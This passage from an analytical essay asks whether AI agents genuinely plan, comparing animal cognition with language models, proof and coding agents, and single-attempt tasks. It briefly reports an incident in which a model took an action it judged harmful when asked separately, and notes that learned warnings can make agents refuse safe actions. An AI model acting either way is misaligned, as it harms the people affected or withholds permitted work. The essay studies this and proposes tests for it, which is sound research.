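The debate so far has treated planning as a single ability that a system has to some degree. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a reason to doubt this in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018). Dennett arranged his creatures as the storeys of a tower, each building on the one below. The evidence from animals fits a tower at the lower levels. In a review of invertebrate learning that Godfrey-Smith uses, every group known to learn by trial and error can also learn that one event predicts another, but many groups, including a nematode worm with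 302 neurons, have shown only the second, simpler ability. An animal could learn which events follow which even if it couldn't tell good outcomes from bad ones.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that above trial and error, the tower probably divides into abilities that can develop separately. One is abstraction. Bees that learn to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to new sizes, even when the smaller one is more like the shape they learned to choose. Another is reasoning about causes. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it learns only associations, it will expect fruit the next time the wind blows, but if it understands the cause, it can shake the branch itself.

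Researchers built a puzzle box to test New Caledonian crows for this kind of understanding. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but, unlike two-year-old children, didn't find the shortcuts the box offered. A model trained on video or text has a similar problem to solve, because it has mostly observed what happened after other people's actions.

Godfrey-Smith also criticises Dennett for sometimes setting the standard for Popperian creatures too low, by counting any animal that uses information to filter its actions before trying them. Godfrey-Smith requires something inside the animal that assesses the consequences. AlphaZero's network alone gives low probabilities to most bad moves, and a language model rarely suggests clearing smoke by lighting a fire. Both fluent systems filter their actions well, but a filter can work by familiarity alone, without assessing consequences.

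It isn't clear which animals meet the stricter standard. Godfrey-Smith thinks some mammals and birds might. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a promising case in rats. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that represent places along the paths ahead become active in sequence, and these sequences closely match where the rat then goes. As with a probe's reading of a network, the match alone doesn't prove that the rat chooses by comparing the paths.

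Language models fit the view of intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities better than the view of it as a tower, in which each level builds on the one below. Above the Popperian creatures, Dennett put Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, which think with tools that others have designed, especially words. A language model learns from a vast amount of written advice before it takes a single action, which would be impossible if the levels had to come in order.

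The resulting abilities are uneven. Language models can describe likely outcomes in detail but, as the four-in-a-row experiments suggest, may hardly use these predictions when they choose. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model also developed unevenly during training, learning which turns were legal and where its goal was before it could locate itself precisely. World Labs treats rendering, simulating and planning as separate functions of a world model but argues that all three rely on the same knowledge of geometry, physics and change.

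This seems the most accurate of the three views. Comparing predicted outcomes is a distinct operation, and a system can be fluent without it. But a fluent system may already have nearly everything the operation uses, including the predictions, the suggested actions and the judgement of what counts as a good result.

### Proofs, programs and quick feedback

By late 2026, AI agents could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. This can look like proof that they plan, since nobody could have stored the answers and the work takes a very large number of steps. Patel makes a smaller version of this argument, suggesting that a model that wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting the problems right.

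But these agents get quick and reliable feedback. A test suite shows whether a program does what it should, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each line. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a guess at any step has a 30% chance of being right. An agent that learns at once whether each guess was right needs about 167 guesses on average to finish, even with no foresight. If it learned only at the end whether all 50 were right, each attempt would have about a 7 in 10²⁷ chance of success.

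Real feedback is usually somewhere between these extremes. A proof checker confirms that a step is valid but not that it is useful. If ten valid steps are available at each of 50 stages and only one of them leads to the theorem, then only one of the 10⁵⁰ valid sequences is a proof. Guessing and checking can't find it. A system that finds it must be able to judge which steps are promising, or which intermediate results to try to prove first.

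That is strong evidence against blind trial and error but weaker evidence of look-ahead. The system's sense of which steps are promising could come from working out where a step leads or from a trained intuition like the priors in AlphaZero's network, and probably comes from both. A finished proof doesn't show how many approaches the system abandoned, or whether it abandoned them because it predicted they would fail or because they had already failed.

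Software gives more informative feedback, since an error message often identifies the faulty line. Foresight matters more for early decisions whose effects appear late. If an agent chooses a poor way to store data, its program may pass every test for days before the agent has to rewrite half of it. An agent that often makes such choices well on its first attempt shows more foresight than one that needs five rewrites, even if the finished programs are equally good.

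Tests that limit feedback, such as Corrêa and colleagues' single-attempt planning tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 games, are therefore better evidence about planning than the most famous achievements are.

Trial with feedback can also be a form of planning if the agent can learn the consequences of an action before they become real. For example, an agent might try three versions of a program on a copy of a database, compare the results and install the best one. The copy serves as a world model outside the agent's network, and mistakes made on it don't damage the real database.

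### When there is no second attempt

Suppose one agent's first attempt at a task is right 60% of the time, and a second agent, which predicts consequences better, is right 90% of the time. If a perfect test detects every failure, the agents can undo their mistakes, and each attempt is independent, their chances of success are:

| Attempts allowed | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
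| 2 | 84% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.999% |

Both agents look excellent when given five attempts, but the first fails four times as often as the second when given only one. An irreversible action allows only one attempt, so success on tasks with unlimited retries is weak evidence of how safely an agent will send a payment, delete the only copy of a file or operate a machine near people. Zhu notes that agents in real environments often can't easily restart from the same point to try again, and that accurate simulators may not exist either.

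Fluency still offers some protection. People have written many warnings about deleting files without a backup, and a model that has learned them can avoid the mistake without simulating anything. Learned warnings fail when the danger comes from an unfamiliar combination of ordinary things, such as an open window, loose papers and a spill. They can also lead an agent to refuse a normally dangerous action when it is safe.

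An agent can also predict consequences accurately and still choose badly, as AISI's incident showed when a model took an action that it often judged harmful when asked about it separately. A useful experiment would give agents unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world, with one attempt at each. Each task would offer an attractive action that causes irreversible damage several steps later, and a safer alternative. Asking agents to predict the consequences in some runs would help show whether a failure came from the prediction or from the choice.
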